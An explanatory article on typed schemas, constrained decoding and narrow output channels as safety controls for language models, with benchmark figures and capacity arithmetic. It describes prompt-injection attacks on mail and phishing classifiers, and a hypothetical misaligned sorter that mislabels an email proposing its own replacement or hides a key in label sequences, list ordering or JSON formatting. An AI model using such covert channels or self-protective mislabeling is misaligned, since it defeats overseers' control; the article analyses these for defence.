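# Typed schemas, constrained decoding and narrow output channels as safety controls

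## What it means to restrict an AI system's output, and what that is meant to prevent

Restricting an AI system's output means letting the system answer only in a form fixed beforehand, such as a number, one item from a list, a sentence in a formal language, or a record with named fields. Developers adopted such limits to make systems more reliable. Ordinary software can do little with a paragraph of prose, and it tends to fail when data arrives with a missing bracket. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for this feature of its Claude models, lists broken syntax, missing fields and inconsistent types as the problems the feature solves. The safety argument, which came later, is that a system that can return only one of three words can't return a recipe for a poison or the contents of someone's inbox. This is true almost by definition, but the system can still return the wrong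 word, somebody has to enforce the limit, and the word has consequences once it arrives.

### Tokens, schemas, tools and agents

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software running the model picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. By default, any token can come next. In *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), OpenAI gives the example of a curly brace, which a model can produce even where it would make the data it is writing invalid.

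That data is usually JSON, a text format in which programs exchange named values. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the type of value each may hold. Anthropic illustrates this with an email in which John Smith asks about a subscription plan and requests a demonstration next Tuesday at 2pm. The schema has four fields: strings of text for his name, email address and plan, and a true-or-false value for whether he wants a demonstration. Anthropic's sample reply fills in all four but omits the time of the demonstration, because the schema has no field for it. The schema doesn't restrict what the strings contain, so the plan field could hold a page of abuse instead of the name of a plan.

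The running example is a much tighter schema. A company has a model read each incoming email and answer "urgent", "normal" or "spam". The schema has a single field, whose type is an enumerated type, or enum, so its value must be one item from a list fixed in advance. The company's mail program reads the answer and rings the recipient's phone, leaves the message in the inbox, or moves it to the spam folder. The model sees one email at a time and can do nothing except answer.

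Many deployed systems are less restricted than the email sorter. One example is an agent, a model that software runs in a loop and supplies with tools, such as a web browser or a program that sends mail. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model receives instructions from the developer and the user, may look up documents, may reason for a while, and then produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to run it with. Software executes the call and adds the result to the text in front of the model, and the cycle repeats. A tool call is itself structured output, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* setting lets a developer require its values to match a schema. An output channel is any route by which what a model produces reaches a person, a program or another model. An agent has many of these, while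 the email sorter is supposed to have only one.

### Asking, checking and constraining

The easiest way to get one of three words from a model is to ask for it in the prompt, the text the developer gives the model. The developer then relies entirely on the model to comply, and the model is the component in doubt. OpenAI reported in 2024 that an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched complicated schemas less than 40% of the time, and that a newer one trained on such schemas reached 93%.

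Newer models still vary a great deal in how often they follow a schema given in the prompt. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models over 3,997 attempts, and the share of invalid replies ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the failures look trivial. In 681 of the 1,126, the model had wrapped its reply in code-block markers, and about half of those replies became valid once Verma removed the markers. Only 8 failures were caused by a value outside an enum, so a bare list of words is probably among the easiest limits for a model to respect. But Verma used ordinary questions about general knowledge and company finances, and none contained text planted to make the models break the format, which a safety limit has to withstand.

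Checking uses an ordinary program to compare the model's reply with the schema and reject anything invalid before it is passed on. Verma's set-up also did this, returning the error to the model and allowing up to three more tries. Of 973 runs, 948 eventually finished and 25 ran out of tries. A company that sorts its mail this way therefore has a fourth outcome, "no valid answer", and has to decide where those emails go.

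Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is generating its output. At each step the software blocks every token that could not lead to an output of the required form, so the model cannot write "Dear colleague" where only three words are possible. This raised OpenAI's score on the same test from 93% to 100%. Anthropic lists exceptions to the guarantee. If the model refuses a request on safety grounds, the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. A reply that hits its length limit may stop halfway through. Enum values can come back with different capitalization, so a program looking for "needs reply" might receive "needs Reply" and find no match.

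The decoder also doesn't enforce some rules. Anthropic's service doesn't support minimum and maximum values for numbers or length limits for strings. An integer field without a maximum can hold a number thousands of digits long, which is enough to encode a passage of text. A schema author who wants an urgency score from 1 to 10 has to list the ten numbers as an enum or check the range afterwards. Verma points out that constrained decoding can't enforce rules linking several fields, such as a requirement that a count match the length of a list.

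Checking and constraining are nearly equivalent for safety, since either one should keep an invalid reply from reaching its reader, and a careful developer will use both. With checking, however, the model produces the invalid text before the checker rejects it. If the checker logs rejected replies, and a person or another model later reads the log, the log is an unrestricted output channel.

### Form, content and effect

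"Structured output" covers limits of very different strength. OpenAI's older setting, JSON mode, limits only form, by requiring valid JSON. The newer setting, which OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide recommends instead, enforces the developer's schema, so it can also limit content. The sorter's enum is about as tight as a limit on content gets, but it doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right word from those allowed. Models get values wrong even without an attacker. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), each of 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

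A limit on effect restricts what the model's answer can cause, and it is imposed outside the model and the schema. If the company changed its mail program to delete spam at once, the model would still choose from the same three words, but a wrong "spam" would destroy a message that the recipient could previously have recovered from a folder. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service employee who can grant refunds. Some customers will succeed in lying to that employee, so the company uses software to cap the refunds. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter rule, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. A sorter that deletes mail breaks this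 rule even if it can output only one word.

### Three threats to the email sorter

Restricting a model's output shifts some of the trust placed in the model to whoever writes the schema, the program that enforces it, and the person or program that acts on the result. As *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes, a product may use separate software for free text, for constrained generation, and for parsing and validation, and a fault in any of them can undo the restriction. Which of these parties must be honest, and which need only be competent, depends on where the danger comes from.

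**Misuse** is the case in which the person making the request wants something harmful. If someone asks the sorter for instructions for making a nerve agent, it answers "spam", or perhaps "normal". Even if the model has learned the instructions, it can't include them in its reply. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* includes a cruder form of the same idea, a cap on the number of tokens in a reply. Limiting the sorter to three words doesn't prevent harm that a one-word answer can cause. A spammer with access to the sorter can reword drafts until one comes back "normal". A patient user might also try to break a long question into many small ones and collect the answers a word at a time. How much they could extract this way depends on how many bits each answer carries.

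A schema can protect against misuse only if someone other than the requester writes it and the program enforcing it runs where the requester can't tamper with it. On commercial services, the developer supplies the schema, so a developer who wants harmful text can define a field that holds text. The company running the model must then rely on its other safeguards, such as the model's trained refusals, which override the schema. Because the requester is also the reader, no protection can depend on what happens after the answer arrives.

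In **prompt injection**, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Wang and colleagues attribute this weakness to models taking in the user's instructions and a stranger's email as one continuous sequence, separated only by textual markers. In a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that OpenAI describes, the planted email looked like a routine note about a company restructuring. It told the assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside URL, and it worked in 50% of tests. The same email could not make the sorter do this, because the sorter has no tool for submitting anything and no room in its answer for an address.

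The email could still cause the sorter to mark it "urgent". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar case in which a separate model reads each file on a computer and returns true or false for whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file can trick the model into classifying it as an invoice. This limit depends largely on the model reading each file separately. If the company gave the sorter a whole morning's mail at once, a single planted email could determine the labels of all the others and send a warning from the bank to the spam folder.

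*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested how often planted text changes a label, using models that, much like the sorter, read a web page and report whether it is a phishing site, a fake page built to steal passwords. The study used 2,000 phishing pages that imitated ten famous brands, and hid a message in each. Without the hidden messages, four models classified every page correctly. With the messages and a simple prompt, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) ranged from 39.9% for GPT-5 to 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. That count includes refusals and broken formats as well as wrong answers. The most effective messages were plain false claims that the page was legitimate, such as a claim that it was part of a university training course, and these succeeded 58.3% of the time even against GPT-5. A combined defence of firmer instructions,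 a list of the brands' real domains and a check on the output cut the rate to 0.3% for GPT-5 but only to 61.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. The output check can have done little to prevent wrong answers, because a false "not phishing" is still valid output. Newer models may resist these attacks better than the 2025 models tested, but adding a schema will not improve their resistance.

An attacker can also exploit refusals. In one technique, Koide and colleagues filled the page with violent or forbidden requests so that the model would decline to answer. If the sorter refused in this way, the email would get no label, and the mail program should not treat a missing label as "normal".

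In this case the schema's author is on the user's side but may be careless. The simple prompt in the phishing study asked for a rationale next to the true-or-false label, which is a natural thing to want. If the sorter's output includes a field like that, an attacker can use a planted email to fill it with a message to staff that appears to come from the sorter. If the mail program also displays the text and loads any linked image, the web request for the image can carry private data out. OpenAI warns that this can happen even when the visible answer contains nothing sensitive. So the reader of the output should act on the label alone. When another model has to act on the result, developers often have one model read the untrusted text and give the tools to a second model, passing only narrow values between them.

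**Misalignment** means that the model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. There may be no hostile user or planted text to look for. The three-word limit stops such a model from writing persuasive letters to the staff, slipping a flaw into a program, or copying out what it has read. It doesn't stop the model from answering correctly for months and then mislabeling one email as "spam", such as one in which an engineer proposes to replace the model. The model could also encode a message in a sequence of labels, if a recipient knows how to decode it.

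Computer security faced this problem long before language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run an untrustworthy program on confidential data and be sure that the program passed nothing to its owner. He observed that even the bill for the service could carry a message, and that restricting the bill's format would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits" but not eliminate it. His scheme also required the customer to trust that the supervisor, the system software controlling the confined program, would not help with the leak.

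For the sorter, the program that enforces the limit acts as the supervisor, so a misaligned model must not be able to tamper with it. This is easy to arrange when the model can only answer, but harder when the same model also works elsewhere in the company as an agent that edits code, possibly including the code of the checker or the schema. The limit also has to cover every channel. Anthropic's grammar constrains the model's direct answer but not its written reasoning or tool calls, so a developer who turns it on and gives the model a tool for sending mail has left at least one channel unrestricted. A valid label may still be dishonest, so the reader needs an independent way to check, at least occasionally, whether emails marked "spam" were spam.

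## How constrained decoding enforces a format

The program that enforces the email sorter's three-word limit changes the model's token probabilities just before the software draws each token. The model's own computation stays the same, so the limit holds regardless of how the model was trained or what text an attacker has put in its input.

### From a pattern to a list of permitted tokens

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, describe a version of the method that later engines build on, and released it as a library called Outlines. They start from a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings. The sorter's would be `urgent|normal|spam`, where the bar means "or". Standard algorithms turn a regular expression into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, a rule giving the next state for each character read, a start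 state, and one or more accepting states in which the string may end. The sorter's automaton has one branch per word. After it has read "ur", only "gent" leads to an accepting state.

The model writes tokens, not characters, so before generation begins the engine works out which tokens each state permits. For every state, it runs the characters of each token through the automaton and keeps the token if the run ends in a live state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a live state as one with a path to an accepting state. Suppose the vocabulary contains "ur", "urgent", "gent", "nor", "mal", "spam" and "Dear". The start state permits "ur", "urgent", "nor" and "spam". The state after "ur" permits only "gent", and no state permits "Dear". The engine allows the end-of-output marker only in an accepting state.

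The permitted set can shrink as the output grows. Willard and Louf give the example of generating a decimal number from a vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the engine blocks only "A". If the model writes ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so the engine also blocks "." and ".2". Because the engine has already stored the permitted sets in a table, finding the right one takes about the same time whatever the size of the vocabulary. The library they compared with theirs checked all 50,257 tokens in its model's vocabulary at every step.

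The rest is arithmetic. Let *p(t | s)* be the model's probability for token *t* after the text *s*, and let *m(t, s)* be 1 if the current state permits *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The engine draws the next token from

$$q(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)\, m(t, s)}{\sum_{u} p(u \mid s)\, m(u, s)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6, "urgent" 0.3 and "spam" 0.1, the mask removes "Dear" and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The engine draws a token, moves the automaton to its new state, and repeats until it draws the end marker.

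### Nested formats and awkward tokens

A finite automaton can't handle unlimited nesting. A JSON record can contain other records, and each opening brace needs its own closing brace, but an automaton with a fixed number of states can only keep track of a limited number of open braces. Engines therefore describe JSON with a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to one another and to themselves. They check the output against this grammar with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton plus a stack. The engine puts an entry on the stack when a nested part opens and removes it when that part closes.

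The stack has no maximum height, so no table can list the permitted tokens for every possible stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for nearly every token, the top entry of the stack is enough to determine whether the token is permitted. With the Llama 3.1 model, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a grammar for JSON, only 1,134 tokens required checking the whole stack. Working out in advance what could follow each rule reduced that number to 120. The XGrammar engine stores the answers for the other tokens and checks these few during generation.

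The difficult tokens are mostly those that cross a boundary in the grammar. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single token made of two closing braces. The first brace closes the inner record. The second closes the outer record, and if that record still lacks a required field, the engine has to reject the whole token. Tokens can also stop partway through a symbol. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model writing the operator "bvand" in pieces. After "b" and "v", only three operators remain possible, but the part of the engine that follows the grammar hasn't moved, because it advances only on complete symbols. A second component therefore has to track progress character by character. Handling these boundaries badly slows the engine down and, according to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), can also significantly reduce accuracy.

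### Masking differs from conditioning

A developer might expect constrained decoding to return what the model would have said, given that it had to say something valid. Statisticians call this conditioning on validity. If *L* is the set of valid outputs, the conditioned probability of a valid output *y* is

$$p(y \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(y)}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y')}$$

so any two valid outputs keep the ratio that the model gave them. *AdapTrack* (2025) adopts exactly this as the goal for constrained decoding. Masking token by token generally misses it, because the mask takes account of whether a token can lead to a valid output but not of how likely the model is to get there.

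A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the only valid outputs are "ax" and "by". The model starts with *a* with probability 0.9 and with *b* with probability 0.1. After *a* it writes *x* with probability 0.01, and after *b* it writes *y* with probability 0.9. Both first tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask removes neither, and the engine picks *a* 90% of the time. The mask then allows only *x* and rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1, so masking returns "ax" 90% of the time. Without the mask, the model would write "ax" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "by" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Conditioning on validity would therefore return "ax" with probability 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%.

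The distortion can occur even when a model's preferences are not so lopsided. Özgü and colleagues use a grammar with 17 valid strings of five binary digits, in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros and a string that starts with 1 can continue in any way. If a model chooses every digit at random, conditioning on the string being valid gives each one a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) traces the problem to the engine committing to a beginning even when its most probable continuations are all errors.

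This can reverse a safety decision with two options. Suppose a model reviews an agent's actions and must reply "Allow" or "Block". Here *a* stands for "Allow", *b* for "Block", and both *x* and *y* for the marker that ends the reply. Without a constraint, the model starts with "Allow" in 90% of cases, but 99 times in 100 it then adds a condition such as "only if the recipient is on the approved list". The mask prevents the model from adding the condition, so a conditional permission becomes an unconditional one. "Allow" then appears in 90% of logged replies, although "Block" leads by ten to one among the bare verdicts the model would have given without the constraint. If the engine always takes the most probable token instead of sampling, the result is "Allow" every time.

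Conditioning would restore the ratio but would still hide that the two valid replies have a combined probability of only 0.099, meaning that without the constraint the model would produce neither about nine times in ten. A developer with access to the token probabilities can compute that total and send cases where it is low to a person. Adding an option such as "unsure" also captures some of the remaining probability.

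Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, reports an example of an uninformative forced choice. A small model, Qwen3-8B, had to explain why its earlier answer to a question had failed, and Outlines restricted the diagnosis to five labels, such as a retrieval error, an invented fact or a formatting mismatch. The model chose the formatting mismatch in 96 of 100 first diagnoses. These outputs were all valid but gave almost no information about what had gone wrong. Masking may not be the main cause. Zhou attributes much of the result to rigid string matching in the evaluation, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking because the comparison group wrote free text rather than choosing a label without a mask.

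### Sampling methods that correct the distortion

When a format allows only a few outputs, correcting the probabilities takes little computation. For the sorter, software can compute the model's probability for each of the three complete answers, including the end marker, and rescale them to sum to 1. This isn't feasible for a format with billions of valid outputs. The ideal correction there would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a valid output. In the example above, that chance is 0.01 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*. Computing it exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is generally impractical, as *GrammarRL* (2026) also notes.

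Rejection sampling avoids the calculation. The software lets the model write freely, discards any invalid output and tries again. The outputs it keeps follow the conditioned distribution exactly, but in the example only 9.9% of attempts are valid, so a valid answer takes about ten tries. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) report in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that the figure is below 1% in many structured formats. Their method, CARS, records every invalid continuation along the path of each attempt and subtracts its probability from later draws.

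Suppose the first attempt in the example starts with *a* and fails. CARS then records that 99% of the probability after *a* leads to invalid outputs, which leaves 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for outputs starting with *a*, against 0.1 for the unexplored *b*. The next attempt starts with *b* about 92% of the time and has about a 91% chance of being valid. Parys and colleagues proved that the samples still follow the conditioned distribution exactly. They also tested CARS on fuzzing, which finds bugs in a program by generating large numbers of inputs. An older adaptive method was in some cases still rejecting more than 99% of attempts after 1,000 samples, while CARS reduced the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. CARS is therefore more useful for someone who needs hundreds of outputs from one prompt than for someone who needs a single decision.

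Other methods start from masked outputs and correct them afterwards. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which the software holds one valid output, repeatedly proposes a replacement, and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(\text{new})\, q(\text{old} \mid \text{new})}{p(\text{old})\, q(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}\right)$$

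Here *p* is the model's own probability for an output, and *q* is the probability of proposing one output when the chain is at the other. If every proposal in the example is a fresh masked sample, the chain always accepts a move from "ax" to "by" but accepts the reverse move one time in 90. In the long run it spends one eleventh of its time on "ax", which matches the correct 9%. If an engine stops the chain early, its outputs are distributed more like masked samples, and Parys and colleagues object that the theory gives no principled way to decide when to stop.

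*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) use sequential Monte Carlo, which grows several partial outputs in parallel and gives each a weight. The software multiplies an output's weight by 0.01 when the mask forces *x* after *a*, and by 0.9 when the output continues from *b* to *y*. From time to time it resamples the outputs, so those with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped. The result is approximate when there are only a few partial outputs.

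Özgü and colleagues tried to learn the correction in advance. For each grammar, they drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model, recorded which were valid, and trained a small predictor to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the engine's current state and the candidate token. Averaged over their grammars, the distance between the actual and the conditioned distribution (measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical) was four to five times smaller than with plain masking. The predictor kept running time within 1.25 times that of masking, whereas the sampling method they compared it with was up to 20 times slower. However, the predictor gives the same estimates for any two texts that leave the engine in the same state, even if the model would continue them differently.

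These corrections matter most when someone reads a forced answer as evidence of what the model "thinks". *ExtractBench* (2026) describes the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as restricting the valid tokens at each step, which is masking. Developers using these services therefore probably shouldn't treat how often a forced answer appears as the model's confidence in it.

### What the guarantee covers

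Constrained decoding formally guarantees that every output that ends normally belongs to the language the engine enforces. This is because the engine allows the end marker only in an accepting state, and the automaton reaches an accepting state only by reading a valid string. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model is confused, manipulated or hostile.

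Constrained decoding doesn't guarantee that the content is correct. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small 2019 model, what year Noam Chomsky was born and allowed only years beginning with 19. The output was 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that produced a valid command to send an email whose body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

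Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee that the output will finish. Any number of opening brackets can begin valid JSON, so a model could keep adding them forever, and Parys and colleagues point out that masked generation may fail to terminate for this reason. Such an output eventually hits the length limit, and an engine that is too strict makes this more likely. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a TypeScript checker that wrongly rejects some legal programs, such as those that refer to a function before defining it. When the checker blocked the natural continuation, the model drifted into improbable text and often failed to finish. With the smallest model, Gemma-2 2B, at the least random setting, 3.4% of constrained attempts hit the token limit and 3.0% hit the time limit, compared with 0.1% and zero without the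 constraint.

The third gap lies between the schema and the language that the engine enforces, because the translation from schema to grammar may be wrong. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-constrained engines, which block some valid outputs, from under-constrained ones, which let some invalid outputs through. Over-constraint makes an engine less useful, but under-constraint is the more serious fault in a safety control, because the developer believes that a limit is in place when it isn't.

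### How current engines perform

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and measured how often each engine accepted a schema and then produced output that matched it. They also ran the open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers the schema language's features in 45 categories.

| Engine | Function-call schemas with valid output | Hard schemas accepted | Hard schemas with valid output | Test categories in which invalid data got through |
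|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 96% | 60% | 41% | 1 |
| Llama.cpp | 95% | 61% | 39% | 7 |
| Outlines | 95% | 47% | 3% | 8 |
| XGrammar | 93% | 69% | 28% | 38 |
| OpenAI | 89% | 9% | 9% | not tested |

The hard schemas have between 100 and 500 fields. OpenAI's row comes from a different and stronger model, so its output rates aren't strictly comparable with the others. Still, the engines clearly follow different policies. OpenAI rejected 91% of the hard schemas and got all the rest right. XGrammar accepted the most and had compilation errors in only 3 test categories, but often by leaving part of the schema unenforced. Outlines had compilation errors in 42 categories and timed out on many schemas. For a safety control, refusing a schema is much better than partly enforcing it, because the developer finds out before deployment.

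These figures date from early 2025, and the engines have improved since, but they still fail silently in some cases. In October 2026 Cao and colleagues tested XGrammar 0.2.8 in its strict mode on 305 schemas. Their own compiler had rejected all of these schemas because of two difficult features for combining conditions. XGrammar accepted 298 of them, and for 124 of those a limited search found complete JSON output that XGrammar allowed and the schema forbids. One schema required a value to match exactly one of several types, including integer and number, but XGrammar allowed 0, which matches both. In another case it allowed 0 where the schema required a record. Cao and colleagues picked these schemas because they were difficult, so the 124 failures don't give an error rate for ordinary use, and no model had to produce the invalid output. The failures still matter for safety because an attacker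 would also look for unusual cases.

The engines do well on plain schemas. In 2026, Chavan tested Outlines and XGrammar on 14 tasks with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of outputs matched the schema, depending on the model. With either engine, all of them did. A single enum like the sorter's is among the simplest schemas possible. Someone writing a schema as a safety limit has good reason to use only such simple features, and to run a separate validator on the finished output in case the engine has dropped a rule without warning. Commercial services can also fail on very large schemas. *ExtractBench* used a schema with 369 fields for company filings, and the services' structured modes produced no valid output for it.

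Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, with a worst case of 19.5 seconds, and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%. Constraints can also save time, because when the format allows only one continuation, such as a field name that has to come next, the engine can insert it without running the model. Guidance does this, and in tests by Geng and colleagues it took about 6.4 milliseconds per token on function calls, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model.

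Agents are harder to serve quickly because each request may come with a different set of tools and therefore need a new grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses the parts that grammars share and postpones some of the preparation until generation reaches it. This cut preparation from over 1,000 milliseconds to about 10 and kept the total time within 6% of unconstrained generation. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a tag that announces a tool call, and the grammar for that tool applies only after the tag. This suits an assistant that has to talk as well as act, but as a safety control it restricts only the tool call and leaves the surrounding text as an unrestricted output channel.

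### Models that don't write from left to right

All of this assumes the model writes one token after another. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and fill in many positions at once over several rounds, and a separate mask for each position doesn't work for them. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives a two-character example in which the output must be a number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position. If the model fills both positions independently, it can produce "..".

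Their solution treats the positions jointly. Within one round, the model's probabilities for different positions are independent, so the algorithm can compute a sum that is infeasible for ordinary models. Working backwards from the end of the text, it computes the total probability of all valid ways to finish from each position and automaton state, then samples tokens using those totals. Each round therefore conditions the model's distribution on valid output instead of only masking invalid tokens. The run as a whole is still an approximation, because exact conditioning across all rounds remains intractable. In a function-calling test with randomly sampled outputs, the method raised Dream-7B's accuracy from 22.3% to 69.0% and added less than 5% to the running time.

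JSON allows the fields of a record to come in any order, so a finite automaton that enforces the format needs a separate state for every possible set of fields already written. A record with 20 required fields needs more than a million states. Earlier exact methods avoided this by imposing a fixed order, which ruled out many valid outputs. Cao and colleagues instead keep the list of written fields outside the automaton and check it during generation. Their system produced valid output in all 2,495 cases of a function-calling benchmark. Allowing any order also raised the share of correct answers from 37.3% to 81.6% for one model, DiffusionGemma, and from 72.7% to 81.6% for another, LLaDA2.2. On the harder schemas collected by Geng and colleagues, the system failed to compile 18.6%, mostly because those schemas used features it doesn't support.

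## How much information a valid output can carry, openly or hidden

Constrained decoding can guarantee that the email sorter answers with one of three words, but it doesn't determine how much someone could learn from those words. That amount matters if a patient user is trying to extract a recipe from the sorter, or if a misaligned model is trying to pass on a password one label at a time. Information theory measures it in bits, and for a simple schema, counting the valid outputs gives the number.

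### Counting valid outputs

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, defines the capacity of a channel as the largest number of bits per use that a sender can reliably communicate through it. Suppose a schema allows *N* outputs and the reader can tell them all apart. A sender who wants to be able to convey any message of *b* bits needs a different output for each of the 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible messages. There are only *N* outputs, so

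$$2^b \le N \quad\text{and therefore}\quad b \le \log_2 N$$

A run of *k* answers, each with *N* possible values, can form *N*<sup>*k*</sup> different sequences, so it can carry at most *k* log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. This bound depends only on how many outputs are possible, so it holds however clever or dishonest the model is and whatever code it shares with the reader.

| Type of answer | Valid values | Maximum bits | Answers needed to carry a 128-bit key |
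|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 | 128 |
| The sorter's enum | 3 | 1.58 | 81 |
| Eight-item enum | 8 | 3 | 43 |
| 64-bit floating-point number | just under 2<sup>64</sup> | just under 64 | 3 |
| Integer with no maximum | unlimited | unlimited | 1, with up to 39 digits |
| Free text | about 128,000 per token | about 17 per token | 1, with 8 tokens |

Encryption keys, the secret numbers that protect encrypted data, are commonly 128 bits long. A sequence of 128 yes/no answers can carry any such key in full, because it can take 2<sup>128</sup> forms, one for each possible key. Two floating-point numbers carry just under 128 bits because the format reserves some bit patterns for infinity and "not a number", which JSON can't express. The figure for free text assumes a vocabulary the size of Llama 3.1's. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks types the same way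 in its security labels, with booleans below enums and enums below strings.

At 1,000 emails a day, the sorter's labels could carry up to 1,585 bits, enough for twelve such keys. The patient user would need about 10,100 labels for a page of 2,000 characters, which takes 16,000 bits at the usual eight bits per character. Compressing the text would cut that number several-fold, but the user would still need thousands of requests, and a company can limit how many it accepts.

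The count has to include every outcome the reader can distinguish. The sorter has a fourth outcome, "no valid answer", which raises its capacity from 1.58 bits to 2. Metere also counts this extra outcome for an agent's tool calls. In that design, software passes on a call only if it belongs to one of *D* declared capabilities, such as reading a file, and otherwise returns a refusal, so each call can carry at most log<sub>2</sub>(*D* + 1) bits. With ten capabilities, the limit is about 3.5 bits per call. Eight calls in a row can form 11<sup>8</sup>, or about 214 million, different sequences, which is just under 28 bits. These figures cover only the choice of capability. A call with a free-text argument, such as the body of an email, can carry far more.

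### A calendar with 63 slots

A list can carry much more information than its individual items suggest. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) considers an agent that exchanges emails with another person to agree on a meeting time. The agent can read the user's calendar, and a malicious recipient may try to get it to reveal the times, places and attendees of other meetings. Suppose the developer therefore lets the agent reply only with a list of hourly slots, chosen from 63 (nine a day for seven days).

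If each reply contains one slot, it carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 63 (about 6) bits. A recipient who keeps turning down the proposed times could collect a 128-bit key in 22 replies, so the developer should also limit the number of rounds.

The developer might prefer to have the agent send all the suitable slots at once. If the list must be in time order and without repeats, each slot is either in it or not, so there are 2<sup>63</sup> possible lists and the capacity is 63 bits. If the slots can come in any order, the list of all 63 alone has

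$$63! \approx 2 \times 10^{87}$$

possible arrangements, and log<sub>2</sub>(63!) is about 290 bits. Allowing shorter lists as well adds less than 2 bits. Allowing repeats with no limit on length removes the ceiling altogether.

To an ordinary reader, all of these arrangements mean that any time would suit. The order of the items could still carry 290 bits, enough for two 128-bit keys or 36 characters of text, such as a client's name and the city of a meeting. An enum on the items wouldn't prevent this, because every item would be a valid slot.

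A few lines of ordinary software can sort the list and remove repeats before sending it. The full list then has only one form, and the capacity for all possible lists falls back to 63 bits. The sorted list without repeats is a canonical form, the single agreed way of writing a given answer.

If ten slots suit both parties, an agent that sends only one can still convey log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, through its choice of slot. A rule such as "propose the earliest" removes this choice, but enforcing it requires a program that knows which slots are free. The recipient still learns that the user is free at the proposed time, which is the purpose of the exchange.

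### Hidden messages and equivalent outputs

Hiding a message inside an output that looks ordinary is called steganography. The calendar shows the general reason it is possible. Suppose a schema allows *G* different meanings and each can take *M* equivalent forms. There are *G* × *M* valid outputs, so the capacity splits into two parts:

$$\log_2(G \times M) = \log_2 G + \log_2 M$$

The first part is the information the output can carry openly. The second is room for a hidden message, because the sender can choose among the *M* forms without changing anything an ordinary reader would notice. If *M* is 1, the second part is zero.

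JSON can represent the same data in many ways. If fields can appear in any order, a record with 20 fields has 20! arrangements, which can hide up to 61 bits. JSON also allows the number one to be written as 1, 1.0 or 1e0, and allows spaces between the parts of a record. The RFC Editor's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* specifies one way to write each piece of data, with strict rules for values and a fixed order for fields. It doesn't reorder list items, because their order can have meaning. A developer using it for the calendar would still have to add the rule that sorts the slots.

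Putting the output in canonical form after generation also avoids the loss of accuracy that Cao and colleagues found when an engine imposed a fixed field order. The engine can allow any order while the model writes, and a separate program can sort the fields before anyone else sees the output.

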